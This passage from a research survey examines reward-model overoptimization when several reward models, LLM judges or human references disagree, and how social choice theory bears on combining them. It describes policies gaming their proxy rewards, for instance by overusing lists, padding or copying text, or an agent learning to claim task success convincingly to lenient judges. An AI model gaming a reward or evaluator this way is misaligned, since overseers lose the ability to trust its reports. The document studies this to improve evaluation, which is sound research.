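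Pretraining made much more difference than fine-tuning. This is a little surprising, because the pretraining runs used the same method and source of text, and only the fine-tuning data contained information about what people prefer.

### Overoptimization without a gold model

Eisenstein and colleagues describe these reward models as underspecified. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces reliably do well on held-out data but behave differently from one another on other data. Here, many reward models fit the preference pairs about equally well, but the pairs do not determine how a model should score responses unlike those in the dataset.

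They also use the word "overoptimization" for a case where optimizing against one reward model fails to raise the score from another trained on the same data. This use makes sense even though neither model is the gold standard, because both models can learn people's preferences only from that data. If two models learned equally well from the data and only one gives a response a high score, the high score probably comes from something specific to that model, such as its random seed, and a developer would have no reason to expect people to like the response.

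This usage has the advantage of not requiring a decision about which model is correct. Its drawback is that the second model may have missed an improvement that the first one correctly detected. When only one score rises, we learn that the data did not settle whether the output improved, which is a weaker conclusion than that it got worse. Even when both scores rise, both models may be wrong.

It also differs from the definition based on a falling gold score. In the best-of-n experiments, the other models' average scores slowly separated from the picking model's but kept rising up to the largest samples, 64 summaries or 32 chat responses. For the largest summary models, each doubling of the sample raised the other models' scores 74 to 78% as much as it raised the picking model's. For the smallest, that figure fell from 83% at the first doubling to 75% at the last.

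### Stronger optimization

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies against individual reward models, sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps, and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. It was lower for pairs of reward models with different pretraining.

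They take this as evidence that optimization increases disagreement. That is probably right, but some of the fall in correlation could occur because optimized policies tend to produce less varied outputs. If the five summaries are nearly alike, small differences between reward models are enough to reorder them. The correlation also compares only summaries from the same stage of training. To locate overoptimization, we need to know whether reward models agree that a later policy is better than an earlier one, and they could agree on that while ranking each policy's own summaries quite differently.

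Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, as the main evaluator for comparing policies. It was more accurate than the others on held-out data (79.5% on summaries and 71.5% on helpfulness), so it was not quite of equal standing. The table shows its average scores for policies trained on the helpfulness task. Each ensemble averages the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a lower penalty means stronger optimization.

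| Penalty | 220 million, single | 220 million, ensemble | 770 million, single | 770 million, ensemble | 3 billion, single | 3 billion, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.25 | 2.65 |

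With single-model proxies, the score eventually falls at every model size, and larger models peak at stronger optimization. The smallest model's score rises from 0.64 at a penalty of 0.3 to its peak in the table's first row. With ensembles, the score falls only for the smallest models. Ensembles whose models shared their pretraining did worse than these ensembles, though usually better than a single model.

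Eisenstein and colleagues worried that T5-XXL might make the same mistakes as the proxies, because it was trained on the same preference data. They therefore used Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, as a second evaluator to compare responses from the optimized and starting policies. For each prompt, they collected 16 judgments, eight with the responses in each order, and used the majority.

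PaLM 2's verdicts showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's scores did. Eisenstein and colleagues ran this check only for policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter models, and report that the win rate fell as policies moved further from their starting point. T5-XXL's average scores for such policies hardly ever fell, and on summaries they rose with every reduction in the penalty. For some of these policies, the two measures apparently moved in opposite directions, so a developer who trusted PaLM 2 would have stopped optimizing earlier than one who trusted T5-XXL.

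This is close to replacing one gold model with another, but the comparison is imperfect. A policy's average score can rise while its win rate falls, if it gains a lot on some prompts and loses a little on many. The two evaluators also have different weaknesses. T5-XXL may have inherited errors from the preference data, while PaLM 2 relied on a handwritten prompt and may have had its own biases.

### Separate halves of the data, and random noise

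An earlier experiment varied the data instead of the seed. As Eisenstein and colleagues describe it, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset. They optimized a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The design resembles hiring the same annotators to label a fresh set of comparisons. It can catch errors that come from a limited sample of pairs. But the two reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so they could share any errors that came from that data. The Google results give a rough idea of how much error shared pretraining might hide. When a model picked from 16 responses, the gap between its score for the pick and the score from another model with the same pretraining was only 27 to 59% of the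 gap when the other model had different pretraining. The figure for Bai and colleagues could be quite different, since their two models also learned from different preference pairs.

Coste and colleagues kept a single gold model throughout and added disagreement as noise. In one version of their experiment, they randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's labels before training the proxies, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimized against five proxies, either by using the lowest of the five scores or by subtracting a penalty when the scores varied. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither method led to overoptimization, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably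 hurt performance.

Coste and colleagues chose 25% label noise because human annotators often disagree at about that rate, but that rate of disagreement implies less noise. Two annotators who each independently flip 25% of labels would disagree on 37.5% of pairs. To disagree on 25%, each would have to flip about 15%.

More importantly, random flips represent only annotator error. They don't reflect a consistent preference, such as one for short answers, and they are no more common on close pairs than on obvious ones. The unaltered gold model also scores the final outputs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that several proxies can recover one standard from noisy labels, but it can't show what happens with two.

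### Errors that all the references share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues did. They looked for ways in which the optimized policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data, and found several that ensembles did not prevent:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of responses written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected responses alike.
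- On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its outputs and copied much longer passages from the original posts.
- On news summaries, where the reward was for factual accuracy, outputs became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

When all the ensemble members give a response a high score, their scores hardly vary, so a penalty for disagreement has almost no effect. Taking the lowest score does not help either. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not for responses far from anything in their training data. There, all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

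A gold model can hide the same problem. If it overrates lists, as the proxies do, its score rises as the policy writes more lists, and the experiment records an improvement. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues found that ensembles worked so well. Eisenstein and colleagues point instead to their own use of human preference data, whereas Coste and colleagues used labels from a model.

Some of these changes may not have been errors. Eisenstein and colleagues identified them by how far the outputs had drifted from the preference data, without asking people whether they liked the results. Some of the changes also involved qualities that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that format and verbosity were among the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Some people may well prefer lists, but when a policy writes half of its responses as lists after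 learning from data where lists made no difference to preference, it is reasonable to suspect an error in the reward models rather than a real preference for lists.

A newer benchmark, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), compared many more evaluators with human verdicts, testing 27 models as judges of AI agents that operate a computer. Each judge read the record of an agent's actions, screenshots and reasoning, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The judges tended to be lenient, accepting failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent claimed to have finished.

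On a set of 284 harder runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, which is close to guessing. The verdicts treated as correct also need some caution, because three human annotators had split on most of these runs and two senior reviewers then settled the verdict together. Another pair might have decided some runs differently, but differences between reviewers would not easily explain why the judges' errors lean so consistently towards acceptance.

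If a developer trained an agent against one of these judges, the agent could learn to declare success more convincingly. Switching to another judge would probably not expose this, because the second judge would tend to accept the same claims.

### Ten heads and ten open models

Two studies from 2025 measured disagreement between reward models more broadly, though neither isolates its cause as well as the Google experiment. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a given response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, so the scores typically differed by a couple of points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2-point gap between two responses raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 50% to 88%.

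However, the ten models are ten output layers on one shared language model. Banerjee and colleagues first trained that model with a single output layer, then froze it, added nine more output layers and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. The layers are therefore less independent than ten separate models would be, which should make them agree more. But because this training was so short, some of the spread in their scores may come from their random starting weights. Banerjee and colleagues checked that the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across layers, so the layers were not just using different zero points. That variance does not measure how often two layers would prefer different responses, though.

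Their optimization experiment is more directly useful. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, against the average of the ten scores, and evaluated them with a separate, larger reward model. By that model's scores, 29% of the copies ended up no better than the starting policy. When they penalized the policy more for moving towards responses on which the ten scores varied, the figure dropped to 5%, with no significant change in the average score. Disagreement between the layers evidently gave some indication of which gains would not appear under another evaluator.

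Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten publicly available reward models from several developers, all ranked high on the public leaderboard RewardBench. Each model scored thousands of possible answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Five models gave their highest scores to "Unconditional love", one to "Sports bra", and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

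The average rank correlation between two models, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.55. Tau is the share of pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two models agreed on about 78% of pairs, which is similar to the agreement rate between two human annotators comparing chat responses.

These models were not strictly equal in standing, since they differed in size, base model and leaderboard position. In a related test with one-word answers, Christian and colleagues found that models close together on the leaderboard tended to rank answers similarly, and that sharing a base model was associated with some additional similarity. The second finding fits the Google result about pretraining. But responses of one or two words are strange for a reward model to score, and the models' rankings might correlate more on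 ordinary paragraphs.

### Language models as judges

Replacing a language model used as a judge can also change which response wins. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched responses, and they agreed on 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases he tested, so a new prompt made about as much difference as a new judge. The samples are tiny and both judges came from the same company, so these figures are weak evidence about stronger models. In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, even the best model judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' own checking programs at a similar rate, on roughly a quarter of desktop tasks. Sun and colleagues did not assume that the models were at fault, since the programs and the tasks can contain mistakes too.

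### Comparing the peaks

The most useful experiment for defining overoptimization would optimize a policy against one proxy, score it with two or more equally trusted gold models, and compare where their scores peak. None of the experiments above does this. Gao and colleagues used one gold model, as did Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues could have scored each policy with 24 other reward models of the same size, but they averaged their best-of-n results over many pairs of models, which hides differences between individual evaluators. They also did not compare the peaks under T5-XXL and PaLM 2.

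Two gold scores can differ and still peak at the same number of samples, but they don't always. In the earlier example with the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, α was 1, β was 0.25, and the gold score peaked at about 150 samples. If a second gold model has an α of 0.75 and the same β, its score peaks at about 25 samples. Between 25 and 150 samples, the first model's score rises while the second's falls. If both constants are instead 25% lower for the second model, it gives every policy a lower score, but the peak stays at about 150 samples because it depends only on the ratio of α to β.

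The Google results do not show which of these cases is more common. The other models' smaller gains could mean that their peaks come earlier, or only that their curves are flatter. The contrast between T5-XXL and PaLM 2 suggests that peaks can move, but those two evaluators differed in much more than their seed.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, offer another way to compare a proxy with a gold model. Average scores can conceal differences among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most during optimization, so they compared whole distributions of scores. They first put the two models' scores on a common scale and then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

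MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are proxy scores for two randomly chosen responses, b and b′ are gold scores, and the function k is larger for scores that are closer together. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Wolf and colleagues studied a common remedy for overoptimization. They optimized a policy, collected new gold labels on its outputs, retrained the proxy and repeated the process for four rounds. In the version that kept the labels from every round and restarted the policy each time, the average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start, but in the final round it stayed positive. The MMD still rose at high KL divergence in every round, so some mismatch remained that the averages did not show.

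The same measure could compare two gold models, but only alongside a comparison of individual responses, because two models can have identical score distributions and opposite preferences. This would happen if one gave high scores to the long half of the responses and the other to the short half. This study also uses only one gold model, so each round of retraining teaches the proxy more about that model's standard, including any preferences that an equally good gold model would not share.

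### From reward models to people

These experiments show that reward models trained on human preferences can pass the same held-out test and still disagree about heavily optimized outputs. A developer therefore can't assume that a test on ordinary responses will show which model to trust on unusual ones. The results also suggest indirectly that two human annotators who both passed a screening test on easy pairs could disagree about heavily optimized outputs.

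But reward models and people may disagree for different reasons. A reward model has to extrapolate from its training pairs, and its random seed can influence how it does so. A person can notice that a summary is twice as long as it should be and half copied from the post without having seen similar summaries before. Optimization might therefore make reward models disagree about outputs that most people would agree are bad. People are perhaps more likely to disagree when optimization produces two polished responses that differ in length or caution.

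Reward models are also more consistent than people. A fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score, so all the disagreement between two reward models is stable, and a policy can learn to exploit it. Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from slips and passing moods, which a policy can't exploit in the same way. So if two reward models agree with each other on 78% of pairs, and two annotators do too, a policy may be able to exploit more of the disagreement between the reward models.

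The opposite is also plausible, because reward models often share training data, base models and methods, while annotators can differ in values, knowledge and culture. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with rankings from a website where people choose which of two things they "rank higher". The average correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two models. For example, people ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the models don't account for some of the gap. Still, agreement between two reward models is poor evidence that either one agrees with people.

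## What theory says about combining several references into one

A developer with several equally trusted references may want to combine them into one, for example by counting votes or averaging scores. Training a single reward model on several people's verdicts already combines them, usually without the developer having chosen a rule. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have worked out which rule this training amounts to and how much its results can differ from those of other reasonable rules.

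### What a reward model learns from pooled verdicts

A reward model's input usually includes the prompt and the response, but not who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the model's input. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, a score taken from a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

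Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them would reduce the loss. At that point, for every response y,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z runs over the responses that annotators compared with y. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. Since σ is an increasing function, a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher Borda count. Ernst Zermelo had already published the same equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

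The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models score every response with the same parameters, which can make their scores reflect the votes less accurately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward function that is linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

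Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried combining two real standards. In Anthropic's preference data, annotators chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%.

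They link the combined model's result to the Borda count, but many other voting rules would have produced a figure between the other two. A version that predicted a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%. This amounts to a different voting rule that gives objections more weight.

### When the majority and the learned score disagree

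Suppose five references rank three responses to a prompt. Three rank X over Y over Z, and two rank Y over Z over X, so a majority of three to two prefers X to Y.

In the usual form of the Borda count, a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. X gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, Y gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and Z gets 2. A reward model fitted to these verdicts therefore scores Y highest. If a policy switches from responses like Y to responses like X, its learned score falls even though a majority vote would count the change as an improvement.

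Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts gives Y a score 0.31 higher than X and 1.55 higher than Z. The table compares the model's predictions with the votes.

| Comparison | References who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 points, but the model gets each response's average win rate exactly right. X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%, both in the votes and in the model. To match these averages, the fit sacrifices accuracy on the individual pairs, including the one that determines whether X is better than Y.

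Neither ranking is a mistake. Most references rank X first and the rest rank it last, while no reference ranks Y last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

The influence of Z, which no reference ranks first, is harder to defend. Without Z, the model would score X above Y. If X and Y are equally common among the sampled responses, Y scores higher only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the sample. A language model often writes the same answer in slightly different words, so a few extra paraphrases of Z could change whether X or Y scores higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but a developer would still have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

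Many developers replace the individual verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Under ideal conditions, according to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). X beats both other responses, so it comes first. The same five references therefore produce opposite rankings of X and Y depending on whether developers take this step, which may look like routine data cleaning.

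### Majority cycles

A developer could avoid the Borda count by using majority votes directly, but majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three references compare the policies that result from light, medium and heavy optimization:

- Reference A ranks light over medium over heavy.
- Reference B ranks medium over heavy over light.
- Reference C ranks heavy over light over medium.

A and C prefer light to medium, A and B prefer medium to heavy, and B and C prefer heavy to light. By majority vote, each step of optimization made the outputs worse, yet the final policy is better than the one it started from. Each reference is consistent on its own, and the cycle appears only when we combine them. The Borda count does not help, because it ties all three policies at three points each.

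The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such cycles can't occur if the policies can be placed along a line so that each reference's scores fall steadily on either side of a single peak. If the number of references is odd and none of them rates two policies as tied, majority votes produce a consistent ranking, and the policy at the median peak comes first. The median policy beats any policy further along the line because every reference that peaks at or before the median prefers it, and those references are a majority. The same argument works in the other direction.

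In the example, reference C breaks the condition because its score falls from light to medium and then rises again. Each curve that Gao and colleagues fitted has only one peak. If every reference followed such a curve along the same optimization run, there would be no cycles. For instance, with peaks at 25, 150 and 1,000 samples, a majority would prefer the policy at 150 samples to any other.

But measured scores are noisy, so real curves may have several small peaks. Policies trained with different methods or proxies may also not fit on one line, particularly if they differ in length, format and caution at once.

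Black's condition also doesn't guarantee that the learned score agrees with the majority. The references in the X, Y and Z example satisfy it when the outputs are ordered X, Y, Z along the line. If these were the outputs after light, medium and heavy optimization, the peak would be at X by majority preference and at Y by the reward model's score.

Another way to deal with a cycle is to choose a mixture of policies. A maximal lottery is a mixture that would, on average, win at least half of the votes against any alternative. In the cycle above, it uses each policy a third of the time. If one policy beats all the others, it uses only that one. This may suit a chatbot that can vary its answers to a controversial question, but it doesn't tell us whether the heavily optimized policy is better than the lightly optimized one.

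### Proxies that can't be hacked

Voting rules try to resolve disagreement between references. A more modest approach is to look for a proxy that never works against any of them, so that a developer could optimize it without taking sides. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide the definitions needed to check whether this is possible. A proxy and a reference are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

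J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's average score on the proxy and J₂ is its average score on the reference. In other words, moving from π to π′ would raise the proxy score and lower the reference score. If there is no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable relative to that reference.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The reference gives one point for each room the robot cleans: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

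If the robot can behave randomly, the second proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the reference. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine days out of ten, and nothing on the tenth, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the reference.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. They call a reward function trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and two reward functions equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

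The proof relies on a policy's average score being a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which its average score rises fastest. Unless the two reward functions share that direction, some small change to the policy raises one score and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues consider one reference at a time, but their theorem implies a result about two that their paper does not state. If two non-trivial references are not equivalent, no non-trivial proxy can be unhackable relative to both. By the theorem, such a proxy would rank all policies in the same order as each reference, which would make the two references equivalent.

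A single reference always has at least one perfect proxy, the reference itself. But when two references rank policies differently, any proxy that doesn't give every policy the same score can rise while the score from one of the references falls.

The theorem applies to the set of all policies and to the set of policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, but not to a finite set, such as a few saved versions of a model. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, every reference has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it.

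A finite set of policies can also have a proxy that is unhackable relative to two references. Suppose reference A ranks heavy optimization over medium over light, and reference B ranks medium over heavy over light. A proxy that scores light at 0 and the other two at 1 never contradicts either reference, but only because it gives equal scores to medium and heavy, the pair they disagree about. Any proxy that is unhackable relative to both references must give equal scores to any two policies they rank in opposite orders, so it can't help a developer decide whether to continue past the point where the references start to disagree.

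The set of policies that a real language model can learn is infinite but doesn't include every policy. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts it might continue, so it can't adjust its response to each text independently. This set therefore probably contains no open set, and the theorem doesn't directly apply. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't.

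They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no training run would move from one to the other. The result for two references rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that optimization will make outputs worse by either reference's standard in practice.

### How far an aggregate can fall short

If no proxy can satisfy every reference, a developer might still hope to do well on average across them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* for a single policy that has to serve everyone. They assume that people belong to several types, each with its own reward function, and that people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model specific to their type.

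Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we could add 10 points to all of one type's rewards without contradicting any of that type's choices. This raises every response's average reward equally, so their order doesn't change. But if the developer wanted to maximize the reward of the worst-off type, the extra points could change which type is worst off, and so which response is best. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average avoids this problem. Their proof covers rules that calculate a response's combined reward from each type's reward for that response alone. They favour weighting everyone equally.

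A developer can't in general learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, because two populations can vote identically but have different average rewards. A reward model learns the Borda count instead, and so does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Their example is about the length of summaries:

| Type (a third of people each) | Short | Medium | Long |
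|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each other length, which gives them the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, but strong enough optimization would still lead the policy to write mostly medium summaries. Two thirds of people would then get a length they like much less than their favourite. If people have stable preferences about length, the disputes over verbosity in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could produce a similar result.

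Shirali and colleagues mainly study which response wins. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people could get only half the best achievable average utility.

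They consider one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons. Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose according to individual Bradley-Terry models with a shared parameter β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

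(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. The formula gives a distortion of 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, achieves this limit. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues proved only that the distortion is at most 2.53 squared, or 6.4, which guarantees about 16% of the best average utility.

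To see how so much utility can be lost, suppose that 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With β = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50 to 50, because the 2.5% almost always choose A and the others reject it only slightly more than half the time. A's average utility is about two and a half times that of any other response, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it from the others.

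Ordinary reward-model training can do much worse if the policy also has to stay close to its starting point, with distortion that can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a response that is very common in the comparisons but that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model mostly learns how well other responses do against this one, and can score a worse one of them above the best. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the distortion still grows exponentially when the compared responses come from the starting policy.

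These are worst cases, and a typical population might lose very little. The calculation also requires utilities measured on a common scale across people. Two reward models may use different scales, so averaging their scores without adjustment would give more influence to the one whose scores vary more.

The lower limit also depends on having few comparisons from each person. A developer who collected many independent judgments of the same pairs from each member of a small panel, and recorded who made them, could estimate each member's utilities up to an added constant and maximize the average. This is another use for repeat judgments, which most preference datasets lack, although people who remember their earlier answers would not judge independently.

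The problem disappears if everyone shares one standard. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume a single true reward and let annotators differ only in how reliably they choose the better response. Their method estimates this reliability from information about the annotators, such as age or gender. This makes sense if disagreement is error. But like Dawid and Skene's method, it can't represent a second standard, so it would treat a group with different tastes as unreliable or adversarial.

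### The case for a fair procedure

All of these results compare an aggregate with a benchmark, such as the majority's choice or the average utility. One reply is that an aggregate doesn't need to match any benchmark. The winner of an election has a right to the office even if another candidate was better. A combined reference could likewise be legitimate because it came from a fair procedure, even if there was no correct standard to discover.

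Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, make a similar case, in slightly different terms, for choosing a procedure deliberately. They expect this to produce fairer systems, wider acceptance, and more accurate answers to questions of fact. A reward model trained on pooled verdicts follows some voting rule anyway, so choosing the rule openly seems better.

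This leaves open which procedure to choose. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each put a different option first. They also discuss Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which shows that no method of ranking three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once: produce a consistent ranking for any set of votes, respect unanimous preferences, not let a single voter dictate the result, and rank any two options based only on how voters rank those two. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why Z could affect the order of X and Y.

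Voters who know a rule can also exploit it. If the three references who favour X pretended to prefer Z to Y, X would win the Borda count with 6 points, against 5 for Z and 4 for Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. The argument from fairness is strongest for people the system will affect, but the references in most experiments are hired annotators, experts or reward models. Fairness does not require representing each of five reward models that differ only in their random seed, so the only reason to combine them is that the result might be more accurate. Treating them equally does not correct an error they share, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

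## Ways to define overoptimization when references disagree

One way to define overoptimization when references disagree is to combine them into one. There are at least five other ways, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. We can compare them using an invented example in which a developer optimizes a policy against one proxy by best-of-n sampling, and three equally trusted references, A, B and C, score the results.

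Suppose each reference follows the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which scores zero. The constants α and β are 0.8 and 0.2 for A, 0.6 and 0.1 for B, and 0.4 and 0.2 for C. The scores therefore peak at d = 2 for A, d = 3 for B and d = 1 for C.

| d | Samples (n) | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
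| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 0.80 | −1.60 | −0.27 |
| 6 | 12 quadrillion | −2.40 | 0 | −4.80 | −2.40 |

If the proxy rewards detail, the selected responses get longer as n grows. C might simply prefer short answers while B prefers thorough ones, or C might be the only reference that detects padding. The scores could be the same in both cases.

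### A hidden truth

The most common definition assumes that there is a fact about how good each response is, and that every reference estimates it with some error. Reference i gives response y a score of

s_i(y) = q(y) + e_i(y)

where q is the true quality and e_i is the reference's error. The policy is overoptimized once further optimization lowers the average of q.

Coste and colleagues define overoptimization as apparent progress on the learned reward model while the policy gets worse by the "true reward function". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly contrasts predicted reward with "true utility". Even Gao and colleagues count the mismatch between their gold labels and human intent as a source of overoptimization, which only makes sense if there is a standard other than the gold model.

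This definition has the advantage of allowing every reference to be wrong at once. If all three references overrate lists, a policy can be overoptimized while all three scores rise. The definition also gives developers a reason to add references, since averaging reduces independent errors.

Nobody can observe q directly, and the same scores from A, B and C are consistent with different peaks in q. If the three errors cancel out at every d, q equals the mean and peaks at d = 1.8, or about 68 samples. If all three references overrate the optimized outputs by 0.2d, q peaks at d = 1.2, or about 10 samples. If they underrate the outputs by the same amount, q peaks at d = 2.4, or about 860 samples.

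*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves in general that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. This is because the scores stay the same if we add some amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error.

Finding an error that all the evaluators share takes outside evidence, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, such as an exact check of a mathematics answer or a judge kept out of the ensemble. One imperfect anchor is not enough, because its own errors cannot be told apart from the evaluators' shared errors. Two anchors with independent errors would solve this in theory. But the two held-out anchors Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to favour opposite responses. Even on mathematics,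 where one anchor was an exact check, a useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs of responses rather than the 80 they had.

A deeper objection is that q may not exist. Steiner argues in the essay *Goodhart* that we can infer a person's values only by choosing a model of that person, and that several models may fit equally well but imply different values. On this view, there are no true values to compare the inferred ones with, so we can only compare them with each other.

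This is more convincing for matters of taste than for mathematics answers, which can be wrong whichever model of the user we choose.

### What a peer's dissent shows

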